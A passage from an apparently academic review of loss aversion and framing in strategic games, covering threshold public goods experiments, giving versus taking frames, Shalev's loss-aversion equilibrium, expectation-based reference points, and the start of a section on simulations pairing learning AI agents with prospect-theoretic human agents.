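*Framing Effects in Public Goods* (Iturbe-Ormaetxe, Ponti and colleagues, 2008) compares two versions of a threshold game. In the gain version, every member of the group wins a prize if enough players pay to contribute. In the loss version, every member loses an amount equal to the prize if too few contribute, and anyone who does not contribute receives a bonus equal to the cost of contributing.

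Suppose the cost is 1 and the prize is 3. These are a player's gains and losses:

| Player's choice | Gain version, enough contribute | Gain version, too few contribute | Loss version, enough contribute | Loss version, too few contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Do not contribute | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Each payoff is 2 lower in the loss version than in the gain version, so a player who cares only about the average payoff will treat the two versions alike. Now suppose that λ = 2 and the value function has no curvature.

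When the good is provided only if everyone contributes, a player in the gain version who does not contribute ends with 0. A player who contributes gains 2 if all the others do too, which has probability q, and otherwise loses 1, which counts as 2. Contributing is better if 2q − 2(1 − q) > 0, so q must exceed 1/2. In the loss version, a player who does not contribute is certain to lose 2, which counts as 4. A player who contributes loses nothing if all the others do too, and otherwise loses 3, which counts as 6. Contributing is better if −6(1 − q) > −4, so q need only exceed 1/3.

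If one contributor is enough, a player who contributes in the gain version is sure to gain 2. A player who doesn't contribute gains 3 if someone else does, which has probability s, and otherwise gains nothing. Contributing is therefore better if s < 2/3. In the loss version, a player who contributes is sure to get 0. A player who doesn't contribute gains 1 if someone else does and otherwise loses 2, which counts as 4. Contributing is therefore better if s − 4(1 − s) < 0, or s < 4/5.

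Loss aversion makes contributing more attractive in the loss version than in the gain version, whether everyone must contribute or one contributor is enough. When everyone must contribute, loss aversion discourages contributions in the gain version, because a player might contribute and get nothing. It has no effect in the loss version, where every relevant outcome is a loss or zero and λ cancels. When one contributor is enough, loss aversion has no effect in the gain version, but it makes relying on others more frightening in the loss version. Without loss aversion, the threshold in both versions would be 1/3 when everyone must contribute and 2/3 when one is enough. With λ = 1.31, the thresholds would be 0.40 in the gain version and 0.33 in the loss version when everyone must contribute, and 0.67 and 0.72 respectively when one is enough.

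In a group of three that needs two contributors, a player may decide not to contribute because they expect too few others to contribute, or because they expect enough others to contribute without them. If each of the others contributes with the same probability, a player with λ = 2 contributes in the gain version when that probability is between 0.37 and 0.77. In the loss version, the range widens to 0.21 to 0.89.

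Unlike this example, the model that Iturbe-Ormaetxe and colleagues used for their predictions includes probability weighting and has a random private cost of contributing for each player. Their general theory allows for curvature, but they leave it out of their numerical predictions. Players contribute if their cost is below a cut-off, and the predicted cut-off is the one that is best for each player when everyone else uses it too.

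Random costs matter most when the public good requires everyone to contribute. In the experiment, the prize was 50 pesetas (about €0.30) and costs ranged up to 55. Nobody should pay more than 50, so each player contributes with a probability of at most 0.91, and the two others both contribute with a probability of at most 0.83. A contribution is then worth only about 41 pesetas. But if nobody pays more than 41, the probability that both others contribute falls to 0.56, and a contribution is worth only 28. Repeating this step lowers the limit to zero, so nobody contributes. Loss aversion does not change this result in the loss version, because λ cancels. The model predicts some contributions there only if players greatly overweight small probabilities.

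### What 144 students did

Iturbe-Ormaetxe and colleagues ran the experiment with 144 students in Alicante. Each student played 24 rounds of each version in groups of three, which changed every round. Half of the students began with the gain version and half with the loss version. The number of contributors a group needed varied from one to three. In each round, students learned this number and their own cost, chose whether to contribute, and then guessed how many of the others had contributed.

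The table compares predicted and actual contribution rates, in per cent. The predictions assume λ = 2 and strong probability weighting, except in the column for average payoffs, which shows how often players without loss aversion or probability weighting would contribute in both versions.

| Contributors needed | Average payoffs only | Predicted, gain | Predicted, loss | Actual, gain | Actual, loss |
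|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 46 | 48 | 36 | 28 |
| 2 | 45 | 13 | 34 | 39 | 46 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 31 | 58 |

The loss version raised contributions when the group needed two or three contributors, as predicted, but lowered them when it needed only one. The effect was largest when everyone had to contribute, with groups succeeding 21 per cent of the time in the loss version and 4 per cent in the gain version. When one contributor was enough, groups succeeded 63 per cent of the time in the loss version and 74 per cent in the gain version.

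Prospect theory predicted the level of contributions poorly. It predicted that contributions would fall as the threshold rose, but in the loss version they doubled. When the researchers estimated the parameters from the students' choices, λ was 1.29 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.88 to 1.70), so the data are compatible with no loss aversion. The estimated probability weighting also had the opposite of its usual shape. With these parameters, the model predicts no contributions in either version when the threshold requires everyone to contribute, but that is the condition in which the two versions differed most.

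The students' response to their own costs is also evidence against loss aversion. In the loss version, the bonus for not contributing often reduces a loss, so loss-averse players should count it double. In the gain version, they should count the cost of contributing double only if the group fails. For given beliefs about the others, they should therefore be at least as sensitive to the cost in the loss version as in the gain version. The students were less sensitive to it in the loss version, where an increase of about 16 pesetas multiplied the odds of contributing by 0.47, compared with 0.30 in the gain version.

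Expectations explain more of the result when success required all three players to contribute. Students guessed that both of the others had contributed 55 per cent of the time in the loss version and 29 per cent of the time in the gain version. Both figures were far too optimistic. At the actual contribution rates, two other players would both contribute about 33 per cent of the time in the loss version and 9 per cent in the gain version. Contributing was therefore worth only about 17 pesetas on average in the loss version and 5 in the gain version, while the average cost was about 28. But the students guessed after choosing, so some may have adjusted their guesses to justify their choices.

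The students' guesses do not support the idea that expectations also explain the reversal with a single contributor. Someone who expects others to prevent a loss has less reason to contribute, but when one contributor was enough, the students expected slightly fewer of the others to contribute in the loss version than in the gain version (0.87 against 0.94 on average).

Diminishing sensitivity offers another explanation, because contributing is safe when one contributor is enough and risky when everyone must contribute. In the example with a cost of 1 and a prize of 3, suppose there is no loss aversion and the exponent is 0.88. When everyone must contribute, players contribute if they believe the chance that all the others will is above 0.35 in the gain version and 0.30 in the loss version, so the condition is still easier to meet in the loss version. When one contributor is enough, players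 contribute if they believe the chance that someone else will is below 0.70 in the gain version and 0.65 in the loss version, so the condition is now easier to meet in the gain version. Diminishing sensitivity therefore predicts both directions correctly, provided that λ is below about 1.27. But these differences are small and hardly account for a gap of 27 percentage points. Ispano and Schwardmann consider the result with three contributors consistent with their own explanation, which is that people tolerate more risk over losses.

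*Framing effects in public goods* (2011), the published version of the study, says that prospect theory predicts higher contributions in the gain version when the threshold is low. The 2008 version treated this result as an exception to the theory. Both descriptions are defensible because the theory's prediction for a single contributor depends on the parameters. With the same strong probability weighting and λ = 1.25, the predicted rates are 46 per cent in the gain version and 42 per cent in the loss version. Since prospect theory can accommodate either result, observing one of them gives it little support.

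The same choices also left students about 22 pesetas a round poorer in the loss version, or a little over €3 across 24 rounds, because they received 1,000 pesetas at the start of both versions. If being poorer reduces cooperation, as it may have done in Sun and colleagues' experiments, this difference would have lowered contributions in the loss version at every threshold. It could then have helped cause the reversal with one contributor, and it would make the effect with three even more striking.

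A later experiment by Ginzburg and Guerra casts doubt on how general the result is. They varied the group size, the cost, the threshold and whether players gave to a common pool or refrained from taking from it. A higher threshold made people more likely to contribute, but the framing had no consistent effect on contributions or on the group's success. However, they compared giving with taking rather than gains with losses.

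### Helping others or harming them

*Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle* (Andreoni, 1994) reports the best-known framing experiment with a linear public goods game, in which no one was asked to take anything. Andreoni wanted to know why people cooperate so much in public goods experiments but tend to behave selfishly in other games with side effects on third parties, such as experiments with shared resources. One difference is that contributing to a public good helps others, while using up a shared resource harms them.

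Andreoni used the game with five players, m = 0.5 and 60 tokens per player, each token worth one cent. Participants in both conditions divided their tokens between the two accounts. In the positive condition, participants read that each token in the group account would earn half a cent for every member. In the negative condition, they read that each token in the private account would reduce every other member's earnings by half a cent. To keep the payoffs identical, participants in the negative condition also received 120 cents automatically in each round.

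Forty students played each version for ten rounds, with new groups every round. On average they contributed 34 per cent of their tokens in the positive condition and 16 per cent in the negative one. In the last round, the figures were 21 and 1 per cent. On average, 35 per cent of participants contributed nothing in the positive condition, compared with 64 per cent in the negative one.

Andreoni concluded that people get more satisfaction from doing good than from avoiding harm. Concern for other people's earnings could not explain the difference by itself, because those earnings were the same in both conditions. Misunderstanding also seemed an unlikely explanation, since only one of the 80 participants failed a test of the incentives afterwards.

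Loss aversion might have lowered contributions in the negative condition if participants treated the automatic 120 cents as already theirs. If the other four players keep 84 per cent of their tokens, the average in that condition, they reduce a player's earnings by about 101 cents. A player who keeps all 60 tokens then ends about 41 cents below the automatic payment, and one who contributes them all ends about 71 cents below it. Keeping a token reduces the loss by half a cent, which counts as much as a gain of one cent when λ = 2. A selfish player whose choices are partly random would therefore contribute less than in the positive condition, where every outcome is a gain. But the instructions also emphasised harm to other people, so we cannot tell from Andreoni's experiment whether the losses mattered.

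### Why taking is not the same as losing

Many later experiments changed where the tokens start. In a giving frame, players start with tokens in their private accounts and decide how many to move to the group account. In a taking frame, the tokens start in the group account and players decide how many to withdraw. A loss frame instead changes whether outcomes lie above or below the reference point.

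In one example, four players have 20 tokens each, m = 0.5, and three of the players each leave half of their tokens in the group account. The fourth player ends with 35 after keeping all 20 tokens, or 25 after contributing them all. These earnings are the same whether the players give or take. If the reference point is zero, every outcome is a gain in both frames, so loss aversion has no effect.

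The frames differ if players compare their earnings with what they would have if nobody moved any tokens. In the giving frame, each player would have 20, because each holds 20 tokens and the group account is empty. In the taking frame, each would have 40, because the group account holds 80 tokens and each token earns every player 0.5. Earnings of 35 and 25 are then gains of 15 and 5 in the giving frame, but losses of 5 and 15 in the taking frame. So a taking frame becomes a loss frame only if players regard their share of the common pool as already theirs, a condition that Ispano and Schwardmann also point out.

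An experimenter can also let people give while everyone faces losses. Cox (2015), in *Decomposing the effects of negative framing in linear public goods games*, separately varied whether participants contributed or took and whether they faced gains or losses. Cooperation fell when participants took rather than contributed, more so among men than among women, but it did not fall when they faced losses rather than gains. This is evidence against the idea that taking frames reduce cooperation by making people feel that they are losing something.

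The loss version in Alicante also changed two things at once. It turned the prize from a gain into something players could lose, and it turned the cost of contributing into a forgone bonus. Someone who would hesitate to pay 20 pesetas might be more willing to turn down a bonus of 20, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of losing the public good. A version in which players both risked losing the prize and paid the cost out of their own money would have helped, but the researchers left it out because every outcome would then have been a loss or zero, leaving no role for loss aversion.

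Researchers have also confused the contrast between giving and taking with Andreoni's contrast between helping and harming. Khadjavi and Lange (2015), in *Doing good or doing harm*, say Andreoni found that people are more selfish when they take from a public account than when they give to one. They report the same pattern, but attribute it partly to the fact that participants in their taking frame had no option to give. Edward Cartwright argued in 2016 that much of the apparent effect of taking might come from instructions that also stressed harm to others.

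Cartwright and Ramalingam separated these two dimensions in *Framing effects in public good games* by running all four combinations with 188 people at the University of Essex. They used the game with four players and 20 tokens each, and the groups stayed together for 20 rounds. The table gives the percentage of tokens contributed and the average percentages of players who contributed nothing or everything.

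| Frame | Tokens contributed | Contributed nothing | Contributed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving, benefit to others stressed | 39 | 28 | 15 |
| Giving, harm to others stressed | 48 | 23 | 22 |
| Taking, benefit to others stressed | 36 | 49 | 27 |
| Taking, harm to others stressed | 35 | 48 | 19 |

Average contributions did not differ significantly across the four frames (p = 0.22). Stressing harm made no clear difference, contrary to Andreoni's result and to what Cartwright and Ramalingam had expected. They suggest that their long and detailed instructions may have made participants less influenced by the wording. The taking frames changed how contributions were distributed. About twice as many players contributed nothing as in the giving frames, but when the instructions stressed the benefit to others, more players also contributed everything. With only 11 or 12 groups per frame,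 the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate effect on the average.

*Understanding the Nature of Cooperation Variability* (Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström, 2013) reports a similar pattern in a much larger Danish experiment. The frame had only a small effect on average cooperation but substantially changed how much people differed. Differences in what participants expected of others explained nearly all of this, while their preferences stayed the same.

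*Cooperation, Framing and Political Attitudes* (2017) uses the same data and gives more detail. The 1,926 participants were recruited through invitations to randomly selected residents of Denmark. They played once in groups of four, with 50 kroner each (about €6.70) and m = 0.5. Contributions were on average 0.8 kroner higher in the taking version than in the giving version, which was not a statistically significant difference. Among people who placed themselves on the political left, contributions were about 2.4 kroner higher in the taking version, a significant difference. Among people on the right, they barely differed. Neither loss aversion nor a general reluctance to harm others would predict this split without further assumptions about who feels it.

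Frames can also change how well people understand the game. In *Framing and Misperception in Public Good Experiments*, the same three researchers found that the frame affected participants' misperceptions of the incentives, and that these misperceptions were linked to the frame's effect on cooperation. A difference in cooperation between a giving and a taking frame may therefore partly reflect confusion, as the difference between gains and losses in the traveler's dilemma seems to have.

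*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) also reports mixed results for framing in a series of linear games, although participants' preferences and beliefs both predicted how much they contributed. Cartwright and Ramalingam conclude from their own and earlier results that any effect of giving versus taking on average contributions is probably small.

Even Andreoni's contrast does not hold for every public good. Isaksen, Brekke and Richter (2019), in *Positive framing does not solve the tragedy of the commons*, found that stressing the benefits to others raised contributions in a linear game, but not in a non-linear public goods game or a game with a shared resource. In those two games, a player does best to contribute less when others contribute more, which works against any wish to match others' generosity. The same is true of a threshold game that needs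 only one contributor, so a frame that makes people more confident that others will contribute can leave the group with fewer volunteers.

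## Reference points set by what players expect

In most of the games so far, the reference point was a fixed amount, such as zero or the player's endowment. People may instead compare what they get with what they expected to get. Those expectations depend on how everyone plays, and how people play may depend on their expectations, so a theory has to determine both together.

### Shalev's loss-aversion equilibrium

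Shalev (1997), in *Loss Aversion Equilibrium*, developed a theory of this kind and published the final version in 2000. It gives a payoff x the value

v(x) = x if x ≥ r,

v(x) = r − λ(r − x) if x < r.

This is the earlier value function without curvature, except that r is added to every value so that values and payoffs are on the same scale. (Shalev's own coefficient is zero for a player who is not loss averse, so λ here is 1 plus that number.)

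Suppose a player with λ = 2 expects an even chance of 3 or nothing. If the reference point is 1, the payoff of 3 keeps its value and the payoff of 0 is worth 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, so the gamble is worth 1 on average. Shalev calls a reference point consistent when it equals the gamble's average value, as it does here. Every gamble has only one consistent reference point, because raising the reference point can only lower the gamble's average value, so they can be equal only once. The consistent reference point is never above the average payoff, which is 1.5 in this example.

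A loss-aversion equilibrium is a combination of strategies and reference points in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' when the player values payoffs relative to their own reference point. Each player's reference point must also equal the value that player expects when payoffs are valued this way.

Shalev proves that every finite game has such an equilibrium. The proof takes any combination of strategies and reference points, finds each player's best responses, and uses the values they bring as the new reference points. A small enough change in the starting combination never creates a best response far from all the previous ones, and any mixture of best responses is also a best response. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that at least one combination leads back to itself. In that combination, each player's strategy is a best response, and each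 reference point equals the value that the player expects to get.

Every Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises remains an equilibrium when players are loss averse. Each player in such an equilibrium is certain of their payoff, so that payoff is their reference point. Switching to another action would bring the same payoff or a lower one, and loss aversion makes a lower payoff look worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection remains the only equilibrium, because each player compares both actions with the same reference point and so defection stays dominant.

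### The stag hunt

In one stag hunt, both players get 3 if they both hunt the stag and 1 if they both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 2. Without loss aversion, a player should hunt the stag if the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so.

For any reference point between 1 and 2, hunting the stag instead of a hare adds 1 to a gain if the other player hunts the stag, and adds 1 to a loss if the other doesn't. The threshold belief therefore solves p = λ(1 − p), which gives

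p* = λ/(1 + λ).

At λ = 2, the threshold is 2/3. In the equilibrium where both players randomise, each hunts the stag with probability 2/3, and the reference point is 1.5. The table shows the check of both conditions.

| Action | Value if the other hunts the stag (probability 2/3) | Value if the other hunts a hare (probability 1/3) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | 3 | 1.5 − 2 × 1.5 = −1.5 | 1.5 |
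| Hare | 2 | 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.5 |

The two actions are equally good, so randomising is a best response. Both have an average value of 1.5, so the reference point is consistent.

Mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium, but it now requires more trust. The hare equilibrium becomes risk dominant for any λ above 1. At Walasek, Mullett and Stewart's λ of 1.31, however, hunting stag is worthwhile if the other player is only slightly more than 57 per cent likely to do the same.

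In chicken, the same mechanism favours cooperation. With the earlier payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 0, the reference point in the randomised equilibrium is 3, and λ = 2 raises the cooperation rate from 50 to 67 per cent.

Subtracting a constant from every payoff has no effect in this theory, because the expected value falls by the same amount, and so does the reference point. In chicken, the predicted rate of cooperation stays at 67 per cent however low the payoffs are, whereas with a fixed reference point it rises and falls. Feltovich, and later Kuper-Smith and Korn, changed behaviour in experiments by lowering the payoffs, which is evidence against expectations as the only reference point.

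Shalev's equilibrium is less straightforward in games that unfold over time. One of his examples has a single player with λ = 2, who first faces an even chance of getting nothing. If that doesn't happen, the player chooses between a sure 21 and an even chance of 40 or 10. Viewed from the start, the plan to gamble is worth 8.33 and the plan to take the 21 is worth 7. But a player who reaches the choice can no longer end up with nothing, so the reference point rises and the gamble is now worth 20, less than the sure 21. If reference points adjust during play, a plan that is best at every stage may not exist. Shalev's existence theorem applies to players who keep their initial reference point. The distinction between fixed and adjusting reference points disappears when all players choose once, simultaneously.

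### What a player can guarantee

Driesen, Perea and Peters (2010), in *On loss aversion in bimatrix games*, object that Shalev's reference points can differ between equilibria of the same game and depend heavily on a player's exact beliefs about the opponent. They propose two more cautious reference points for games with two players:

- In a maximin equilibrium, the reference point is the highest payoff that a single action can guarantee against all the actions the opponent might take in that equilibrium.
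- In a safety-level equilibrium, it is the highest value that the player can guarantee against anything the opponent could do, including by randomising, when the player counts losses from that same value.

In the stag hunt, both reference points are 1 when the other player may choose either action, because hunting hares guarantees 1. Any reference point between 1 and 2 gives the same threshold, so a player still cooperates only if they believe the other will cooperate with probability above λ/(1 + λ). All three theories therefore predict the same effect in the stag hunt.

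Safety-level equilibria always exist, but maximin equilibria may not. Driesen and colleagues give an example in which each player has three actions, the first player has λ = 2, and the second is not loss averse. If the first player's reference point is 0, the opponent uses only two actions, against which the first player could guarantee 4. If the reference point is 4, the opponent uses all three, and the first player can guarantee only 0. Neither reference point matches the payoff the first player can then guarantee. A maximin equilibrium always exists if one of the players has at most two actions.

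Loss aversion can also lead a player to choose an action with a lower average payoff than a coin toss between two others. Suppose one action always pays 2. Of two other actions, one pays 5 and the other pays 0, and the opponent's move determines which. Tossing a coin to choose between those two gives an average of 2.5 whatever the opponent does. But with r = 2 and λ = 2, the payoff of 0 is worth −2, so the coin toss is worth only 1.5, and the player may prefer the sure 2.

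Being thought loss averse can also help a player. Driesen and colleagues examine two-action games whose only equilibrium involves randomising, and suppose that one player wrongly believes the other is loss averse. To keep the other player indifferent between their two actions, the mistaken player shifts towards the action that gives the other a chance of their highest payoff. Depending on the payoffs, this shift can help or hurt the misjudged player.

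### Comparing the result with everything that might have happened

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a different kind of expectation-based reference point in 2006 and 2007. In their theory, people compare what they get with each outcome they thought possible, weighted by its probability. Someone who expected an even chance of 0 or 10 and receives 4 feels a gain of 4 and a loss of 6, each weighted by one half. Dato, Grunewald and Müller applied this theory to games in *Expectation-Based Loss Aversion and Strategic Interaction* (2015) and published a revised version with Philipp Strack in 2017.

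A player's utility in this theory is the payoff itself plus η times each gain, minus a larger multiple of each loss. The difference between the two multiples is the net weight on losses, Λ. Including the payoff itself, the slope for gains is 1 + η and the slope for losses is 1 + η + Λ, so on the scale used so far

λ = 1 + Λ/(1 + η).

With η = 1, a λ of 2 corresponds to Λ = 2. These are the values in Dato and colleagues' main example.

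Expectations can enter a decision in two ways:

- If a player has had time to think about the game beforehand, their expectations are fixed when they act. A plan is then credible only if the player still wants to carry it out, given that they expected to.
- If a player has to choose without much time to think, their expectations adjust to the choice. The player compares each action on the assumption that they will expect its consequences.

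The difference matters in the stag hunt. Suppose η = 1 and λ = 2. With fixed expectations, a player who has planned to hunt the stag will do so if the other player's chance of cooperating is at least 1/2, the same threshold as without loss aversion. A player who has planned to hunt hares will switch to the stag only if that chance exceeds 2/3. Between the two thresholds, a player will carry out whichever plan they made. Loss aversion therefore makes players keep to their plans, including plans to cooperate.

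With expectations that adjust to the choice, loss aversion discourages cooperation much more strongly. Consider a gamble that pays a higher amount with probability p and a lower one otherwise. The player gets the lower amount while having hoped for the higher one with probability p(1 − p), and gets the higher amount while having feared the lower one with the same probability. Losses weigh more by Λ, so the gamble is worth

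average payoff − Λ × p(1 − p) × spread,

where the spread is the difference between the two amounts. Hunting the stag has a spread of 3, and hunting hares has a spread of 1. At Λ = 2, the stag is the better choice only if the chance of cooperation is above 81 per cent.

In chicken with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Dato and colleagues find that loss-averse players with fixed expectations swerve 60 per cent of the time in the randomised equilibrium, compared with 50 per cent without loss aversion. When expectations adjust to the choice, a player prefers to swerve unless the other player is more than 81 per cent likely to swerve. Both versions make swerving more attractive, as Shalev's theory does.

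### When no equilibrium exists

Players whose expectations adjust to their choice are reluctant to randomise. In the stag hunt with Λ = 2, both actions are worth 1.5 at the 81 per cent threshold, but tossing a coin between them is worth only about 1.15, because the coin makes the payoff more uncertain and so adds possible disappointments. *Mixture Attitudes of Expectation-Based Loss Aversion* (Kawanaka, 2023) shows that this reluctance does not depend on a particular formula for gains and losses.

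This is a problem for games that have no equilibrium without randomisation. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever the players do, one of them would want to switch, so in standard theory both must randomise. If the payoffs are slightly asymmetric, loss-averse players refuse to, and the game has no equilibrium. (In the symmetric version, heads and tails carry exactly the same risk in equilibrium, so mixing them does no harm.)

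An equilibrium is easier to guarantee when players' expectations are fixed. A player may be willing to randomise if they expected to do so, although normally at most one mixture of any given set of actions is credible. The 2015 paper proved that an equilibrium exists in some special cases, including all games with two players and two actions. Dato, Grunewald and colleagues (2017) report in *Expectation-based loss aversion and strategic interaction* that one always exists.

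Sudden changes in the reference point can also prevent an equilibrium. Metzger and Rieger (2018), in *Non-cooperative games with prospect theory players and dominated strategies*, prove that an equilibrium exists if reference points vary continuously with the strategies, and give an example of how it can fail to exist otherwise. A person chooses between payoffs of 1 and 2 and may randomise. The reference point is 1 if there is any chance of getting 1, and 2 if there is none. The person wants to keep a small chance of getting 1, so that 2 feels like a gain, but would always prefer an even smaller chance, so no choice is best.

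Probability weighting creates a similar difficulty, even if the reference point is fixed. In standard theory, a person who is indifferent between two gambles is also indifferent between either one and any mixture of them. Phade and Anantharam (2020), in *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players*, prove that cumulative prospect theory has a related property, called betweenness, only when it reduces to standard theory. In one of their examples, a woman prefers a 34 per cent chance of $20,000 to a 17 per cent chance of $30,000. She would rather have a device choose between them, with 16 chances in 17 of picking the first, than take either directly, because the mixture includes a 1 per cent chance of $30,000, which she overweights. But if the device picked the second gamble, she would want to switch to the first, so she must be unable to override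 its choice.

People with other weighting functions dislike mixtures, and a game may have no equilibrium if players must deliberately choose their own mixtures. The usual solution is to treat a mixture as a description of beliefs. Each player takes one definite action, but the others are unsure which, and they give positive probability only to actions that are best responses. Keskin (2016), in *Equilibrium Notions for Agents with Cumulative Prospect Theory Preferences*, proved that equilibria exist for players with these preferences in finite games. Waldner and colleagues adopt a version of equilibrium in beliefs from Leclerc's doctoral thesis. Leclerc proved that this equilibrium exists even when reference points depend on the strategies, provided that the reference points vary continuously within fixed limits.

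Dato and colleagues point out that this interpretation also restores equilibrium for players reluctant to mix. The mixture can instead describe a large population in which some people always take one action and the rest always take the other.

Probability weighting also affects correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. A traffic light does this for drivers at a crossroads. In standard theory, any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. Phade and Anantharam (2017), in *On the Geometry of Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, show that under cumulative prospect theory the set of correlated equilibria can split into separate pieces. A group could then be unable to move gradually between pieces without passing through arrangements that somebody would want to break. The set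 does not split in games with two players and two actions each, such as the stag hunt, chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. These games also have equilibria in which nobody randomises, and probability weighting does not change those.

### How a loss-averse player can prefer a dominated action

The proof that loss aversion cannot make a selfish player cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma assumed a single reference point for both actions. If the player's expectations adjust to the choice, each action has its own reference point, and the player can prefer to cooperate.

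Suppose that T = 10, R = 6, P = 0.5 and S = 0, the other player cooperates with probability 0.2, and the net weight on losses is Λ = 3.

| Action | Possible payoffs | Average payoff | Cost of possible disappointment | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6 or 0 | 1.2 | 3 × 0.16 × 6 = 2.88 | −1.68 |
| Defect | 10 or 0.5 | 2.4 | 3 × 0.16 × 9.5 = 4.56 | −2.16 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, and twice as much on average. But a player who defects has a 20 per cent chance of getting 10, and hoping for it makes the much more likely 0.5 a large disappointment. A player who cooperates gives up some money to lower their expectations and avoid that disappointment.

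This works only if expectations adjust to the choice. Suppose η = 1 and the player already expects the consequences of cooperating. Switching to defection at the last moment then raises the player's value from −1.68 to 0.96, because every payoff improves while the expectations stay the same, so the plan to cooperate is not credible. Dato and colleagues prove that, with fixed expectations, a dominant action is the only credible plan, however loss averse the player is.

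In general, cooperation beats defection if

Λp(1 − p)[(T − R) − (P − S)] > p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S).

The right-hand side is the average payoff that the player gives up by cooperating. The left-hand side is the disappointment that cooperating avoids, which is positive only if T − R is greater than P − S. The smallest Λ that makes the two sides equal for some belief is

(√(T − R) + √(P − S)) / (√(T − R) − √(P − S)).

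This value is always at least 1, which agrees with Dato and colleagues' proof that a dominant strategy is safe when Λ is no more than 1. It is 2.09 in the example and 5.83 in the earlier prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2. The exception therefore occurs only when a player gains a lot by exploiting a cooperator and loses very little by cooperating with a defector.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in the example, because a player who is certain that the other will defect prefers 0.5 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate prefers 10 to 6. Cooperation is the better choice only when the probability that the other cooperates is between about 8 and 59 per cent.

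In a large population whose members meet at random, the game works like chicken around the upper limit, so the share of cooperators tends to return to 59 per cent. Most members of a selfish population could therefore, in principle, keep cooperating even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But the lower limit is a tipping point, as in the stag hunt, so a population that starts with fewer than 8 per cent cooperating would end with none.

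### Is such strong loss aversion realistic?

Both actions have negative values in the table even though no outcome of the game is below zero, which is a reason for doubt. This player would rather receive nothing for certain than play a game in which they cannot lose money. With Λ = 3, the same player would turn down a free lottery ticket if the chance of winning were below two-thirds, whatever the prize.

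Λ = (1 + η)(λ − 1), so it depends on both λ and η, the weight people put on gains and losses relative to the payoff itself. With η = 1, Brown and colleagues' mean λ of 1.955 gives Λ = 1.91, and Walasek, Mullett and Stewart's 1.31 gives 0.62. A Λ of 3 would require a λ of 2.5. At Λ = 2, the exception would be possible only in games where T − R is more than nine times P − S.

Even those figures may be too high, because they are based on the assumption that participants in betting experiments used the status quo as their reference point. If their reference point was instead what they expected given their choice, a person who accepts a coin toss only when the gain is at least twice the loss has a Λ of only 2/3. A Λ of 1 means demanding a gain at least three times the loss, and at 2 or more a person would reject every such bet, however large the gain. On this calculation, the exception could apply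 to a strongly loss-averse minority in games with suitable payoffs, but is unlikely to apply to the average player. In the stag hunt, however, a Λ of 2/3 still raises the threshold from 50 to 65 per cent, close to the 67 per cent in Shalev's theory.

Metzger and Rieger describe another apparent exception, using cumulative prospect theory with a fixed reference point of 7. One action always pays 5, and another pays 6 or 7 with equal probability. Their player prefers the sure 5 because they set the value of each payoff equal to the payoff itself, which gives the reference point a value of 7, and because the weights on 6 and 7 add up to only about 0.71. In the usual form of the theory, the reference point has a value of zero. The sure 5 is then a loss of 2 and the other action loses at most 1, so the player chooses the better action. This agrees with *On prospects and games*, in which Rindone,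 Greco and Di Gaetano find that prospect theory preserves dominant strategies in games with two players and two actions.

### Evidence from competitions and matching

Shalev suggested measuring people's loss aversion, letting them learn about each other's, and then having them play games in which the equilibrium depends on how loss averse the players are. There seem to be no direct tests of this kind for the stag hunt or the prisoner's dilemma, but there is evidence from other strategic settings.

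Dato and colleagues cite a contest experiment that David Gill and Victoria Prowse published in 2012 as support for Kőszegi and Rabin's theory. Pairs of participants competed for a prize by positioning sliders on a screen, and the second saw the first one's score before starting. Each extra point raised a participant's chance of winning by the same amount, whatever the other had scored, so someone who cared only about the prize and the effort had no reason to respond to the rival's score. Yet second movers worked less hard when the first had done well. The formula for a two-outcome gamble predicts this, because when the chance of winning is low, raising it also raises the player's hopes, which makes losing more painful.

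The closest evidence on dominated choices comes from systems that match people with places, such as students with schools. Many of these systems use an algorithm called deferred acceptance. In standard theory, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under this algorithm. *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, by Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin, reports that participants still often choose rankings that avoid small chances of good outcomes, both in experiments and when the stakes are high. The paper shows that expectation-based loss aversion could make some of these choices intentional, and it reanalyses data from an experiment with a simpler version of the algorithm.

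The behaviour does not require an extreme Λ, because the chances involved are small. If expectations adjust to the choice, a chance p of something better is unattractive when p is below 1 − 1/Λ, which is 20 per cent for Λ = 1.25. Some participants may instead have misunderstood the rules, or left out a school because they thought applying was pointless.

An experimenter could test for the same motive in a prisoner's dilemma with a large T − R and a small P − S by telling participants what share of earlier players cooperated. Someone who wants to return kindness should cooperate more as that share rises. A player who cooperates to avoid disappointment should cooperate when the share is moderate, and defect when nearly everyone or nearly no one cooperated.

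## Learning agents with prospect-theoretic values

Equilibrium theories assume that players' expectations already match how others play. Agents in a simulation can instead start out knowing little, learn from their payoffs and adjust their reference points as they play. Waldner and colleagues ran such simulations with the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, chicken and four other games. They modelled AI systems as maximising their average payoff and people as following prospect theory, and paired the two in every combination.

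### How the agents choose and learn

The simulations contain three types of agent:

- The AI agent learns by trial and error and chooses the action with the highest estimated payoff.
- The "learning human" also learns by trial and error, but applies prospect theory to its estimates before it chooses.
- The "aware human" knows all the payoffs and does not learn. For each of its own actions it works out the opponent's best reply, and it then chooses the action that leads to the better outcome.

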